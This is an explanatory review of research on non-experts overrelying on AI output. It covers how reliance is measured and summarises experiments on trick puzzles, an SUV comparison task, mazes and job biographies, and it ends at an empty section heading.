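# When non-experts accept AI output without checking it: the effects of task complexity and iteration

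## What counts as relying too much on AI, and how is it measured?

Psychologists and researchers in human–computer interaction use the term *reliance* for what people do with an AI's output once they have it. For example, a person with no design training might ask an AI system for a school fair flyer and print what it produces. The flyer may be good, or it may have the wrong date or a headline that nobody can read from across a corridor. The person may miss such faults because they don't know how to spot them or because they didn't look. Choices like this became common once chatbots that run on large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce new text) came into general use.

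*Overreliance* is accepting an output that is wrong, or worse than what the person could have reached by checking or revising it. *Underreliance* is ignoring or rejecting an output that is right. Reliance is *appropriate* when people accept right outputs and reject or fix wrong ones. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about 50 papers by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, attributes overreliance to people underestimating their own ability or overestimating the system's, and underreliance to the reverse.

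An older term, *automation bias*, comes from research on automated aids in cockpits and hospitals. People make commission errors when they follow an aid's wrong advice, and omission errors when they miss a problem because the aid did not flag it. For example, someone makes an omission error if they ask a chatbot to proofread a flyer and then print the wrong date because it wasn't in the chatbot's list of corrections.

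A wrong date on the flyer is clearly an error. Whether accepting a dull layout counts as overreliance depends on the flyer's purpose, since another hour of work would improve almost any first draft. If the flyer only has to tell parents when to come, a dull one with the right date is good enough, and using the first output (the AI's initial version, before anyone asks for a change) is a sensible way to save time. A study that counts every unedited output as overreliance will find far more of it than a study that counts only errors.

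### Reliance and trust

Reliance is an act, distinct from the attitude of trust. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat overreliance strictly as behaviour and point out that people can rely on systems for reasons other than trust, such as saving time or reducing their workload.

People's stated trust in AI only partly predicts how much they rely on it. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), questionnaire answers about trust correlated at r = 0.425 with how often people followed the AI's recommendation, accounting for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained of invented facts and weak mathematics but still relied on AI heavily. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review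 of questionnaires for AI users, argues that a trust score, high or low, cannot establish good judgement by itself. Surveys of trust are therefore weak evidence about how many wrong answers people accept.

### Non-experts, hard tasks and the cost of checking

A non-expert is a person without training or long practice in the task at hand, whatever their experience with AI. A programmer who uses chatbots all day is still a non-expert at designing a flyer. Most of the experimental evidence concerns non-experts. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, selected from 729 search results, that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Twenty of them used lay people or online crowd workers. Many of the tasks were unrelated to what the participants knew, and half of the studies report this kind of limitation.

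*Task complexity* is a property of the task itself. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, use Wood's 1986 scheme, which assesses complexity by how many pieces of information and actions a task involves, how much they depend on one another, and how much they change while the person works. *Difficulty* is how hard a particular person finds the task, so making the same flyer can be easy for a designer and baffling for a parent.

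The time and effort needed to check whether an output is right is a separate quantity. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) illustrates it with a maze. Deciding whether any path leads from entrance to exit can take a long search, but if the AI draws a path, a person can trace it in seconds. The drawn path is less useful in other cases. If it runs through a wall, another path may still exist, and if the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to one exit hardly helps. The person checking also has to know what a valid path is. On the flyer, anyone can compare the date with the calendar, but judging whether the colours will still look right from a cheap printer takes experience that a non-expert lacks.

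### The main measures

The most direct measure is the share of wrong advice that people accept. Experimenters show people a mix of right and wrong outputs and count how many of the wrong ones they accept. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured overreliance in some form. Someone who rejects all advice gets a perfect score on the share of wrong advice accepted, so experimenters also need to measure how much right advice people reject. This share also doesn't show whether the advice caused a mistake, because the person might have made the same one alone.

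To measure how much AI advice influences people, researchers ask for an answer, show the advice, then ask again. The *switch fraction* is the share of cases in which people change their initial answer to match the AI's. For numerical estimates, researchers use *weight of advice*, which is the distance a person moves toward the advice divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. Someone who guesses 100, is told 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of advice of 0.5. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) recorded changes in both answers and confidence after people discussed a question with a chatbot. Measuring confidence captures persuasion even when people don't switch answers.

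None of these figures shows whether a change was for the better. Two other measures do, and *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) gives them in simple form. *Relative AI reliance* tracks switches to an AI's correct answer, and *relative self-reliance* tracks how often people keep their own correct answer when the AI is wrong. Both measures exclude cases where the person starts out wrong and the AI is also wrong, a gap that matters for non-experts. Raees and Papangelis compare three scoring methods: one counts an uncorrected error of this kind as overreliance, another as "detrimental reliance", and the third as not applicable.

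The two-step procedure, which 20 of the 22 experiments used, differs from ordinary AI use because it makes people think before they see the AI's answer. People who want a flyer, for example, rarely sketch one before asking a chatbot to make it.

For longer outputs, researchers can measure how much of the text people edit. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest *edit distance*, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another, scaled for length. A low figure could mean that someone read every line and found nothing to fix, or that they never read the text. Stylistic edits can also produce a high figure while leaving a false claim in place.

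Counting revisions is also an unreliable measure of checking, because a user can ask for a blue background without checking anything. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, looked instead for visible scrutiny in real chatbot conversations. Of 368,644 user replies to a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% asked for support or disputed the answer. The rest count as accepting it, but the records don't show whether users clicked on sources or searched in another window, so some of them may have checked carefully without saying so.

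A more unusual measure is how much people will pay to use the tool. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and then bid for the chance to use it on new ones, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. A random draw set the price, and people who bid at least that much paid it and used the tool, so it made sense to bid what the chance was worth to them. Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Someone who expected the same success rate again, and cared only about average winnings, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. People were therefore cautious and reacted rather weakly to the extra errors, though success also depended on their own written instructions, which they may have doubted. Because people bid before the new output exists,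 their bids measure willingness to use the tool and cannot show whether they check what they get.

### Why a high acceptance rate proves nothing

In an invented example, an AI answers 40 yes-or-no questions and gets 10 wrong. Ana accepts 38 of the answers and Ben accepts 30. Rejecting an answer means giving the opposite one. Both of the answers Ana rejects are wrong. How many questions Ben gets right depends on which ten answers he rejects.

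| User | Overreliance (wrong answers accepted) | Underreliance (right answers rejected) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, rejecting 2 wrong answers | 8 of 10 (80%) | 0 of 30 (0%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| Ben, rejecting the 10 wrong answers | 0 of 10 (0%) | 0 of 30 (0%) | 40 of 40 (100%) |
| Ben, rejecting 10 at random (average) | 7.5 of 10 (75%) | 7.5 of 30 (25%) | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Ben, rejecting 10 right answers | 10 of 10 (100%) | 10 of 30 (33%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |

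Ben's acceptance rate is 75% in every row, but his accuracy ranges from 50% to 100%. Ana accepted 38 of 40 outputs (95%), and those acceptances could all have been correct if the AI had made only two errors, although her rate looks careless here.

Rules of thumb that compare rates do not make the acceptance rate a good measure of overreliance either. Figliè and colleagues list several in use. Under one, people rely too much if they accept suggestions more often than the system is right. By that rule Ana relies too much, since she accepts 95% of suggestions and the system is right 75% of the time, but Ben does not, even in his worst case. Under another, people rely too much if they accept wrong suggestions more often than right ones. That rule gives the reverse result, with Ben relying too much in his worst case and Ana not.

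In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate how often a person follows the AI from how well they choose when to follow it. They count only cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's, so suppose that Ana and Ben disagreed with the AI at first on all 40 questions, and that an ideal judge could spot all ten of its errors. Always following the AI gives 30 right answers and the ideal judge gets 40, so the possible gain is 10. An ideal judge forced to accept 38 of the AI's answers, as Ana did, would get 32 right, the same as Ana. Her whole loss therefore comes from accepting too often, and it is (40 − 32)/10, or 0.8 of the possible gain. An ideal judge forced to accept 30, as Ben did, would get all 40 right, so any loss of Ben's comes from choosing the wrong ones to accept. In the worst case he gets only 20 right, a loss of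 (40 − 20)/10, or twice the possible gain.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) notes that on yes-or-no questions, appropriate reliance and final accuracy are the same thing, because overriding a wrong answer automatically produces the right one. On other questions, a person can spot the AI's error and still be unable to fix it. Fok and Weld imagine two people who sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right 10% of the time. Both recognise perfectly when the AI is right, so their reliance is equally good. But one is 80% accurate alone and the other 50%, so with the AI they reach 82% and 55%.

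The random row in the table is the most relevant to non-experts. A person who cannot tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones gets 75% by accepting everything and loses accuracy by rejecting some at random. Most experiments grade by outcome, which counts those ten accepted errors as overreliance. Fok and Weld prefer to grade the strategy, and consider accepting appropriate whenever the AI can be expected to do better than the person, even if its answer turns out to be wrong. That seems fairer to someone who had no means of checking, but it is too generous to someone who could have caught the errors in ten seconds each. It also assumes that people have some idea of how accurate the AI is.

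### Work with no single right answer

All of these calculations need an answer key and treat each output as wholly right or wholly wrong. Passi and colleagues point out that both assumptions often fail for generative AI. For example, a flyer can have the right date, a clumsy headline and a good picture, and there is no answer key for the headline.

Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging such cases by outcomes, counting a person as overrelying if they use the AI and fail to achieve what they wanted. For a flyer, that could mean counting how many people turned up. More often, researchers ask experts to rate the work without knowing how it was made. The experts need to rate the AI's first output as well as the final piece, so that researchers can tell whether the person improved it or made it worse. To measure originality, researchers also need to compare the work with what other people made,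 because fifty flyers may each look fine but be nearly the same. Designers are prone to *fixation*, which means staying close to an early example, including its flaws.

Comparing a person's text with the AI's draft shows how much of the draft they kept. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) had 47 people do two writing tasks about an O. Henry short story, one with an AI suggestion and one without. They compared every text with the AI's on shared words, grammatical structure, meaning and sentiment. The texts written without AI are an essential baseline, because texts about the same story will be similar anyway. On a scale where 1 is the closest match in meaning, texts written without the suggestion averaged 0.64 and those written with it averaged 0.68, a difference that chance could explain. Overlap in words, structure and sentiment did rise with the suggestion, mostly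 in the task where the AI supplied a full answer rather than bullet points.

Welzel and Vincent call this *adoption* and reserve *overreliance* for cases where it does harm, such as when a school essay is meant to show the student's own reasoning or when the text no longer expresses the writer's view. The suggestions in their experiment contained no errors, and staying close to a good draft may well have improved some of the writing. To show that someone kept too much, researchers need a rating of quality or a test of what the writer learned, as well as a measure of similarity.

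## How often do people accept a wrong answer from a chatbot?

In experiments, people who ask a chatbot a question and get a wrong answer usually accept it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found that they did so 73.2% of the time, based on three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials (a trial is one person working on one problem). This figure excludes trials in which people chose not to ask the chatbot. It also comes from trick questions and a chatbot that was wrong about half the time, so it does not apply directly to ordinary use.

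### Seven trick questions and an unreliable assistant

Shaw and Nave used seven problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each suggest an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The participants saw reworded problems because many people know the originals. They typed in their own answers.

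A chat window running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, appeared next to each problem. People could ask it for help or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the obvious wrong one, varying at random from problem to problem. It gave a short explanation and sounded equally confident in both cases. Shaw and Nave preregistered all three experiments, recording their predictions and planned analyses in advance.

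Study 1 tested 359 people in a university laboratory. Of these, 121 were randomly assigned to work alone, and they got 45.8% of the problems right. The other 238 could use the chat assistant. They got 71.0% right when the assistant was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

These averages include the many problems on which people never opened the chat. They opened it on 54.4% of the problems where it would give the right answer and 52.8% of those where it would give a wrong one. When they opened it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, so they could tell the two apart only a little.

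People accepted the error on about 42% (52.8% of 79.8%) of all the problems where the assistant would have given a wrong answer, including those where they didn't ask it. The pooled 73.2% likewise covers only the trials where people opened the chat and the assistant was wrong. People opened the chat on about half of the trials, so they accepted fewer than 40% of all the planted errors. The higher rate, for trials where people opened the chat, is closer to the situation of someone at home who has already decided to ask a chatbot.

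Many people who accepted a wrong answer would have got the problem wrong anyway, because the assistant made the same mistake that people tend to make on that puzzle. Access to a wrong assistant lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all problems. If the whole drop came from problems on which people opened the chat, accuracy on those problems fell by about 27 points. So for every 100 wrong answers people saw, they accepted about 80 but solved only about 27 fewer problems than they would have alone.

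Even this unreliable assistant helped overall. People who had it scored about 51% on average across the two kinds of problem, roughly five points higher than people working alone. They scored 25.2 points higher when it was right and 14.3 points lower when it was wrong. If they had behaved the same way with a worse assistant, it would have had to be right only 36% of the time for them to match people working alone.

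People's confidence rose more than their accuracy when they had the assistant. They rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 for people working alone. If these ratings are guesses at the percentage of right answers, people with the assistant were overconfident by about 26 points and people working alone by about 20. Confidence did not reliably fall among people who happened to face more wrong answers, which suggests that they missed most of the errors.

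### A 30-second limit

Study 2 had 485 participants, most of them online. Everyone had the assistant on all but one randomly placed problem, and about half had only 30 seconds per problem. On the problem without AI, 46.9% of people with unlimited time got the right answer, compared with 32.6% of those with the time limit. On the problems with AI, accuracy was 51.9% for people with unlimited time and 38.9% for those with the limit.

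The time limit did not make people follow wrong answers more often. Once they had opened the chat, they followed 74.6% of its wrong answers with unlimited time and 72.3% with the limit. With the limit, they also followed fewer of its right answers (67.4%, down from 80.3%). Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the limit changed how well people told good advice from bad.

Yet in their pooled analysis of all three studies, Shaw and Nave report that time pressure increased uncritical acceptance. The results differ mainly because the pooled analysis separates people who rejected a wrong answer and solved the problem from people who rejected it and still got the problem wrong. The first column below is calculated backwards from the rounded changes they report.

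| What people did with a wrong answer | Ordinary conditions | 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted it | about 76% | 80.0% |
| Rejected it and solved the problem | about 18% | 6.2% |
| Rejected it and still got the problem wrong | about 6% | 13.8% |

People rejected wrong answers nearly as often under the time limit (20% of the time, compared with about 24% without it), but they seldom found the right answer in time. Shaw and Nave compare acceptances only with correct rejections, in which the person also found the right answer. There were about four acceptances for each correct rejection in ordinary conditions and about 13 under the limit. Using a statistical model, Shaw and Nave estimate that this ratio rose by a factor of 3.19. If all rejections are counted, the ratio rose by a factor of only about 1.3. The estimate of 3.19 is also very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from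 1.03 (almost no effect) to 9.88.

The 80.0% in the table and the 72.3% from Study 2 should describe the same people, but they don't match. The two analyses may treat unanswered problems differently, because someone who runs out of time has neither accepted nor rejected the advice. In both analyses, the time limit mostly hurt people's ability to replace a wrong answer with a right one.

### Pay and immediate feedback

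In Study 3, Shaw and Nave tested whether people would accept fewer wrong answers if they received feedback and a bonus for answering correctly. They recruited 450 people online. One group earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and found out after every problem whether they had got it right. The other group got neither the bonus nor the feedback.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
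|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI answers rejected, once consulted | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Right AI answers rejected, once consulted | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |

People with the bonus and feedback rejected more than twice as many wrong answers. They also rejected fewer right ones, so they had not simply become more suspicious of the assistant. They still accepted 57.7% of the wrong answers they saw.

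The design cannot show whether the money or the feedback did more, because the same people got both. The feedback also told them something that chatbot users rarely learn so quickly, namely that the answer they had just copied was wrong. (Other ways to prompt checking, which don't need an answer key, come later.)

The bonus and feedback did not reduce the drop in accuracy caused by a wrong assistant. Accuracy was 11.7 points lower with a wrong assistant than with no assistant when people received neither, and 18.7 points lower when they received both. The gap was larger with the bonus and feedback because people who tried harder solved many more problems alone. These differences are rough estimates because each person did only one problem without AI.

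Participants in Study 3 also rated their confidence after each problem. They were more confident with the assistant available (82.2 out of 100, compared with 77.5 without it), and about equally confident whether the assistant was right or wrong.

Across the three studies, people who trusted AI more accepted more wrong answers. A person one standard deviation above average on a short trust questionnaire had 4.4 times the odds of accepting a wrong answer rather than correctly overriding it. The odds were less than half as high for people who scored one standard deviation above average on a two-minute intelligence test or on *need for cognition*, a questionnaire measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. In Study 2, however, neither score reliably predicted who followed the AI. Participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the problems, so some may have reported high trust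 because they had just relied on the assistant.

### Is "cognitive surrender" something new?

Shaw and Nave call what they observed *cognitive surrender*, which means adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). Shaw and Nave's theory adds AI as a System 3, outside the brain. When people surrender, they skip the deliberation and treat the AI's answer as their own.

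They distinguish surrender from two older ideas. *Cognitive offloading* means handing part of a task to a tool while still doing the reasoning, such as using a calculator to add up a budget. They say *automation bias* concerns specific errors, while surrender is a wider tendency to depend on the AI for judgement.

Shaw and Nave infer the difference between surrender and offloading from whether a person opened the chat and whether the final answer matched the AI's. If the AI was wrong, they count following it as surrender and correctly overriding it as offloading. Someone who read the explanation, worked through the problem and made the same mistake therefore counts as having surrendered, while someone who distrusted the answer and solved the problem alone counts as having offloaded. When the AI was right, the records don't distinguish people who agreed after careful thought from people who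 copied the answer without thinking.

Accepting a wrong answer is a commission error, which the older term "automation bias" already covers. "Cognitive surrender" adds the hypothesis that people accept wrong answers because they stop deliberating. Their high confidence after wrong answers fits this hypothesis, but also the simpler explanation that they expected the chatbot to be right. Shaw and Nave reasoned that if people defer because they think the AI is accurate, feedback about errors should weaken their deference. In Study 3, feedback and a bonus together weakened it considerably, so expectations about accuracy probably explain a good part of the behaviour.

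A more direct test would record how long people spend on a problem after seeing the AI's answer, or ask them to justify their own answers. Shaw and Nave expect people who surrender to give shorter justifications.

They also concede that surrender is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a system with a better record can be the best choice, for instance in assessing risks. Surrender was reasonable even in their experiments. Someone who copied every answer would have got about half of the problems right, slightly more than the 45.8% that people in Study 1 managed alone, and few people would expect a chatbot to fail on half of a set of short puzzles. Fok and Weld prefer to judge the strategy instead of the outcome, and by that standard much of this acceptance was appropriate. But the answers were also easy to check. Anyone who adds the price of the bat to the price of the ball can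 see within seconds that 10 cents is wrong.

### From trick questions to ordinary use

The planted errors were unusually convincing because each matched the answer that people's intuition was likely to suggest. This probably raised the acceptance rate, since a mistake that conflicts with what someone already believes gives them a reason to look again. But people could check the answers with simple addition, which probably lowered the rate compared with questions that need specialist knowledge, such as a tenant's question about a clause in a lease.

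The assistant was also far less accurate than the chatbots people now use, because GPT-4o had hidden instructions to fail and newer models rarely get puzzles like these wrong. Suppose someone asks a chatbot 100 questions. If it gets 50 wrong and the person accepts 80% of those, they end up with 40 wrong answers. If it gets two wrong and they accept both, they end up with two. The share of wrong answers accepted is higher in the second case, at 100% rather than 80%, but the person ends up with 38 fewer wrong answers.

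The three experiments cannot show whether people accept a larger share of errors when errors become rare. This seems likely, because a long run of good answers gives people little reason to check the next one. A better model's remaining errors may also be on harder questions, where non-experts are least likely to notice them. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that they used one type of task in a single session, and they leave open whether trust grows or falls with experience.

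### A wrong answer about cargo space

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) studied a more everyday question and an error that the AI made without being told to. They asked 90 online workers to imagine running a city delivery service and to choose between two SUVs, five times. The better SUV had more cargo space, with the seats folded down, relative to its length. The researchers randomly gave each person either an ordinary search engine or a search tool built on GPT-3.5, which replied in plain sentences without links.

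The AI tool handled the first four comparisons well. People who used it chose correctly 95.3% of the time, compared with 92.3% for ordinary search, a difference that chance could explain. They took 1.6 minutes per choice instead of 3.4. The fifth comparison involved the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, for which the model tended to give the cargo space with the seats up, making the roomier vehicle look like the smaller one. Here, only 47% of people with the tool chose correctly, compared with 93% of those with ordinary search.

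Of the 51 people with the AI tool, 27 got a wrong answer from it on the fifth comparison, and all 27 chose the wrong vehicle. The other 24 got right answers from the tool and chose correctly, so they had no mistake to catch. Nobody asked again about a measurement after getting a wrong answer. Among people who made a single query, most of those who got a wrong answer had pasted in the question from the instructions, while those who got a right answer had tended to put it in their own words.

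Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues noted in an earlier version of the paper, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), that the tool's cargo figure was abnormally small for a large SUV. A car dealer would probably have noticed this. The participants, whose bonus did not depend on the answer, did not look into it, and afterwards they rated the AI tool no less reliable than search engine users rated the search engine.

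This is stronger evidence of overreliance than the puzzles provide, because the 93% shows that people could have found the right answer in a couple of extra minutes. Access to a misleading tool lowered accuracy by 46 points here, compared with about 14 in Shaw and Nave's first study. But the researchers chose this single comparison because the model tended to fail on it, so the result cannot show how often such failures happen. The experiment also dates from the spring of 2023, and some participants complained that the tool did not link to its sources. Many AI search tools now do, which makes checking easier for people who open the links.

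In a second experiment, 120 people made few follow-up queries even though these were easy to make. Spatharioti and colleagues used an older model, GPT-3, and gave it the correct measurements for every query except the first one in the last comparison. One more query would usually have exposed the error, but only 26% of people who saw plain text chose the right vehicle.

For two other groups, the tool marked measurements in red when the model had assigned a low probability to the number it produced. One of these groups also saw high-probability measurements in green. Accuracy was 53% with red alone and 58% with both colours. On the last task, 31 people in these groups began with a full comparison question, and about half of them (15) made a useful follow-up query, compared with two of 19 who saw plain text.

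### Unchecked AI output at work

Surveys show how common unchecked use is outside experiments, though they rely on people's own accounts. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Two in three employees said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it. KPMG, a consulting and accounting firm, helped fund the survey, but a University of Melbourne team conducted it independently.

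The figure was 51% in New Zealand and 57% in Australia, according to two 2025 reports by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, *Trust attitudes and use of AI New Zealand snapshot* and *Trust in AI global insights 2025 Australia snapshot*.

These are percentages of people, so they don't show what share of AI outputs go unchecked and can't be compared with the 73.2% from the puzzles. An employee would answer yes whether the unchecked output was a lunch invitation or a contract. Much of the unchecked output was also probably right.

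The survey's question about mistakes comes closer to measuring harm. Over half of employees worldwide said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. The figure was 46% in New Zealand and 59% in Australia. People can only report mistakes they have discovered, so the SUV buyers who rated their tool as reliable would have had none to report.

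## Does a harder task make people rely on AI more?

People generally follow an AI's advice more often as a task gets harder, and they accept more of its mistakes. Harder tasks usually take more effort to check, and people who doubt their own answer have little reason to prefer it to the AI's. But some hard tasks become easy to check once the AI shows its working and others don't, which explains much of the disagreement between experiments.

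### Is checking worth the effort?

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh, not necessarily consciously, the benefit of checking an AI's answer against the effort it would take. They reject the view that overreliance is an unavoidable result of mental shortcuts or misplaced trust. For example, people rarely send an auto-suggested reply to an important email from their boss, because a mistake could have serious consequences. People also readily overrule a virtual assistant that has misunderstood them, because the error is obvious.

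Vasconcelos and colleagues put their account in words, but some simple arithmetic (an illustration, not their own formula) shows how it works. Let p be the chance that the AI is right, q the chance that the person is right after checking, R the reward for a right answer, and c the cost of checking, with time and effort converted into money. Checking is worthwhile when

(q − p)R > c

Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, a person who checks is right 95% of the time, and a right answer earns 50 cents. Accepting the AI's answer earns 40 cents on average and checking it earns 47.5 cents, so checking adds 7.5 cents. Vasconcelos and colleagues paid most of their participants $4 for 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute. If people value their time at that rate, a six-second check is worth doing because it costs 2 cents, but a one-minute check isn't because it costs 20 cents.

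With an AI that is right 94% of the time, the same check is worth only half a cent, so even six seconds is too long to spend on it. This assumes that people who check are right 95% of the time whatever the AI says, which would be true if they solved the problem from scratch. People who look for mistakes in the AI's answer will do better with a better AI. To get from 80% to 95%, they have to find and fix three-quarters of its errors. If they fix the same share of the better AI's errors, they reach 98.5%, and the check is worth 2.25 cents. On either assumption, a better AI gives people less reason to check, because it makes fewer errors.

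| AI is right | Person is right after checking | Reward | Value of checking | Longest check worth doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 50 cents | 7.5 cents | 22.5 seconds |
| 94% | 95% | 50 cents | 0.5 cents | 1.5 seconds |
| 94% | 98.5% | 50 cents | 2.25 cents | 6.75 seconds |
| 80% | 95% | 1 cent | 0.15 cents | 0.45 seconds |

When a task is harder, checking the AI's output usually takes more time or effort and is less likely to lead to the right answer. Both are reasons to accept the output. But the AI may also make more mistakes on harder tasks, which is a reason to check more. This account therefore doesn't imply that people will always rely on AI more when a task is harder.

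People also have to guess all of these quantities, and non-experts may guess badly. They may not know how often the AI fails on a task like theirs, or how long a proper check would take. The formula also includes only the person's own reward. For example, if a flyer has the wrong date, most of the harm is to the parents who turn up on the wrong day, so the person who made it may skip a check that would have been well worth doing for the group as a whole.

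### Mazes of three sizes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five online studies with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four possible exits the path from the start of a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In pilot tests, people working alone were right 83.5% of the time, so neither people nor the AI were clearly better at the task.

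The mazes were grids of 10×10, 25×25 or 50×50 squares. The researchers first tested them on six people, and kept a small maze only if all six solved it and a medium or large one only if at least one person failed. The AI was equally accurate on all three sizes, whereas in ordinary use its accuracy may vary with difficulty. Participants practised with feedback, alone and with the AI, and then did the main set of mazes without feedback.

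In the first study, 340 people saw the AI's suggested exit either alone or with a highlighted path leading to it. Researchers call such additions *explanations*, because they show how the AI reached its answer. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall. Half the participants did small and medium mazes, and the other half did only large ones.

People who saw only the suggested exit accepted more wrong answers in medium mazes than in small ones, and Vasconcelos and colleagues report that overreliance was highest in large mazes. The highlighted path made no reliable difference in small or medium mazes. In large mazes, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers and were more accurate overall. On the scale of the study's statistical models, overreliance rose more than twice as much from small to medium mazes as the path reduced it in large mazes.

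These results mostly fit the account. A small maze is easy to solve, so a highlighted path saves almost no effort. In a large maze, following the path is much quicker than searching for the way out.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also predicted that the path would help in medium mazes. Their estimate was in that direction but too uncertain to rule out no effect. They don't report a direct test of whether the path helped more in large mazes than in medium ones, so the evidence that explanations help only when a maze is very hard is weaker than the evidence that they help in large mazes.

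In the second study, another 170 people saw the AI's path written as directions ("left, left, up, right") beside the maze. To check it, they had to match each word to a step on the grid. People with written directions accepted more wrong answers than those with highlighted paths, in both medium and large mazes. They did no better than people who saw no path. The directions contained the same information as the highlighted path, so the effort of using them probably made the difference. The comparison is weaker because the researchers didn't assign people to the two kinds of path at random. They recruited this group later and compared it with people from the first study.

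In their third study, Vasconcelos and colleagues made the AI's errors as obvious as they could. Fifteen people did large mazes in which the highlighted path turned blue after going through a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong answer. The group was tiny, and a real system that could detect the wall could correct its answer instead. Still, the result suggests that people don't defer to an AI when they can see that it is wrong.

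The fourth study tested the part of the account about rewards. The researchers gave 114 people large mazes and paid them a bonus of 1 cent for each correct answer in one half of the study and 50 cents in the other. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was 50 cents. Unlike in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, feedback did not change along with the bonus, so this is better evidence that people check more when they have more to gain.

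In the last study, 76 people valued the AI's explanations most where these saved them the most effort. They chose between earning 100 credits for doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer for doing it with an explanation. The lower offer started at 50 credits. It fell each time someone took it and rose each time someone turned it down, so after five choices it was close to the point where the two options seemed equally good. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in small ones. In medium mazes, they gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted path than for written directions. These sums were small, since 19 credits were worth about 2 cents.

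Mazes suit the account unusually well because each has one right answer, nobody needs special knowledge to check it, and a path through a wall is certainly wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues had first run two studies with a more ordinary task, in which people answered questions about either one or five paragraphs from Wikipedia. They stopped both studies early because the predicted effects did not seem to be large. They suspect that the longer text was not much harder because people could skim it for key words, and many participants did report skimming or searching. This explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the results. They also say they don't know how far their findings apply to open-ended work with no single correct answer.

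### Guessing jobs from short biographies

*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) seems to show the opposite. In its experiment, explanations reduced overreliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones.

The 200 participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. They first judged some biographies alone, then others with an AI's suggestion. For about half of the participants, the tool also highlighted the words that had counted most for and against its answer. The AI was right on 14 of the 19 biographies that mattered, or about 74%. Participants didn't learn how accurate the AI was or whether their own answers were right.

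Zhang and colleagues measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they worked without AI. If a is the share of people who chose the most popular answer, the difficulty score is

1 − (a − 0.2)/0.8

The score is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when people spread evenly over the five jobs, as they would if they were guessing. About 92% of people agreed on the easiest biography in the experiment (a score of 0.1), and about 47% agreed on the hardest (0.66). Because the score measures how hard it is to choose an answer, not how hard it is to find the right one, a biography that misled nearly everyone in the same way would count as easy.

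People accepted the AI's wrong answers far more often on hard biographies than on easy ones. On easy biographies, people who saw highlighted words accepted fewer wrong answers than people who didn't. This benefit shrank as the biographies got harder, and on the hardest ones, people who saw highlights accepted slightly more wrong answers.

Some of the increase with difficulty would have happened without AI. Answers to hard biographies vary more by definition, so more people were likely to pick the AI's wrong answer without seeing it. Zhang and colleagues could check this because other participants had judged the same biographies without AI. Seeing the AI's wrong answer made people more likely to choose it at every level of difficulty.

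The evidence about the highlights is weaker. Their effect on agreement with the AI changed with difficulty, but this was only just statistically significant (p = 0.039), and the change in their effect on accuracy was not significant. When Zhang and colleagues compared each group with people working alone, they found no reliable difference between the groups with and without highlights at any level of difficulty. *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance* (Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues, 2024), a related laboratory experiment with 34 people, found that heat maps over blurry images made no significant difference on easy or hard decisions. The evidence that this kind of explanation fails on hard decisions is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helps on easy ones.

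### Why the two experiments disagree

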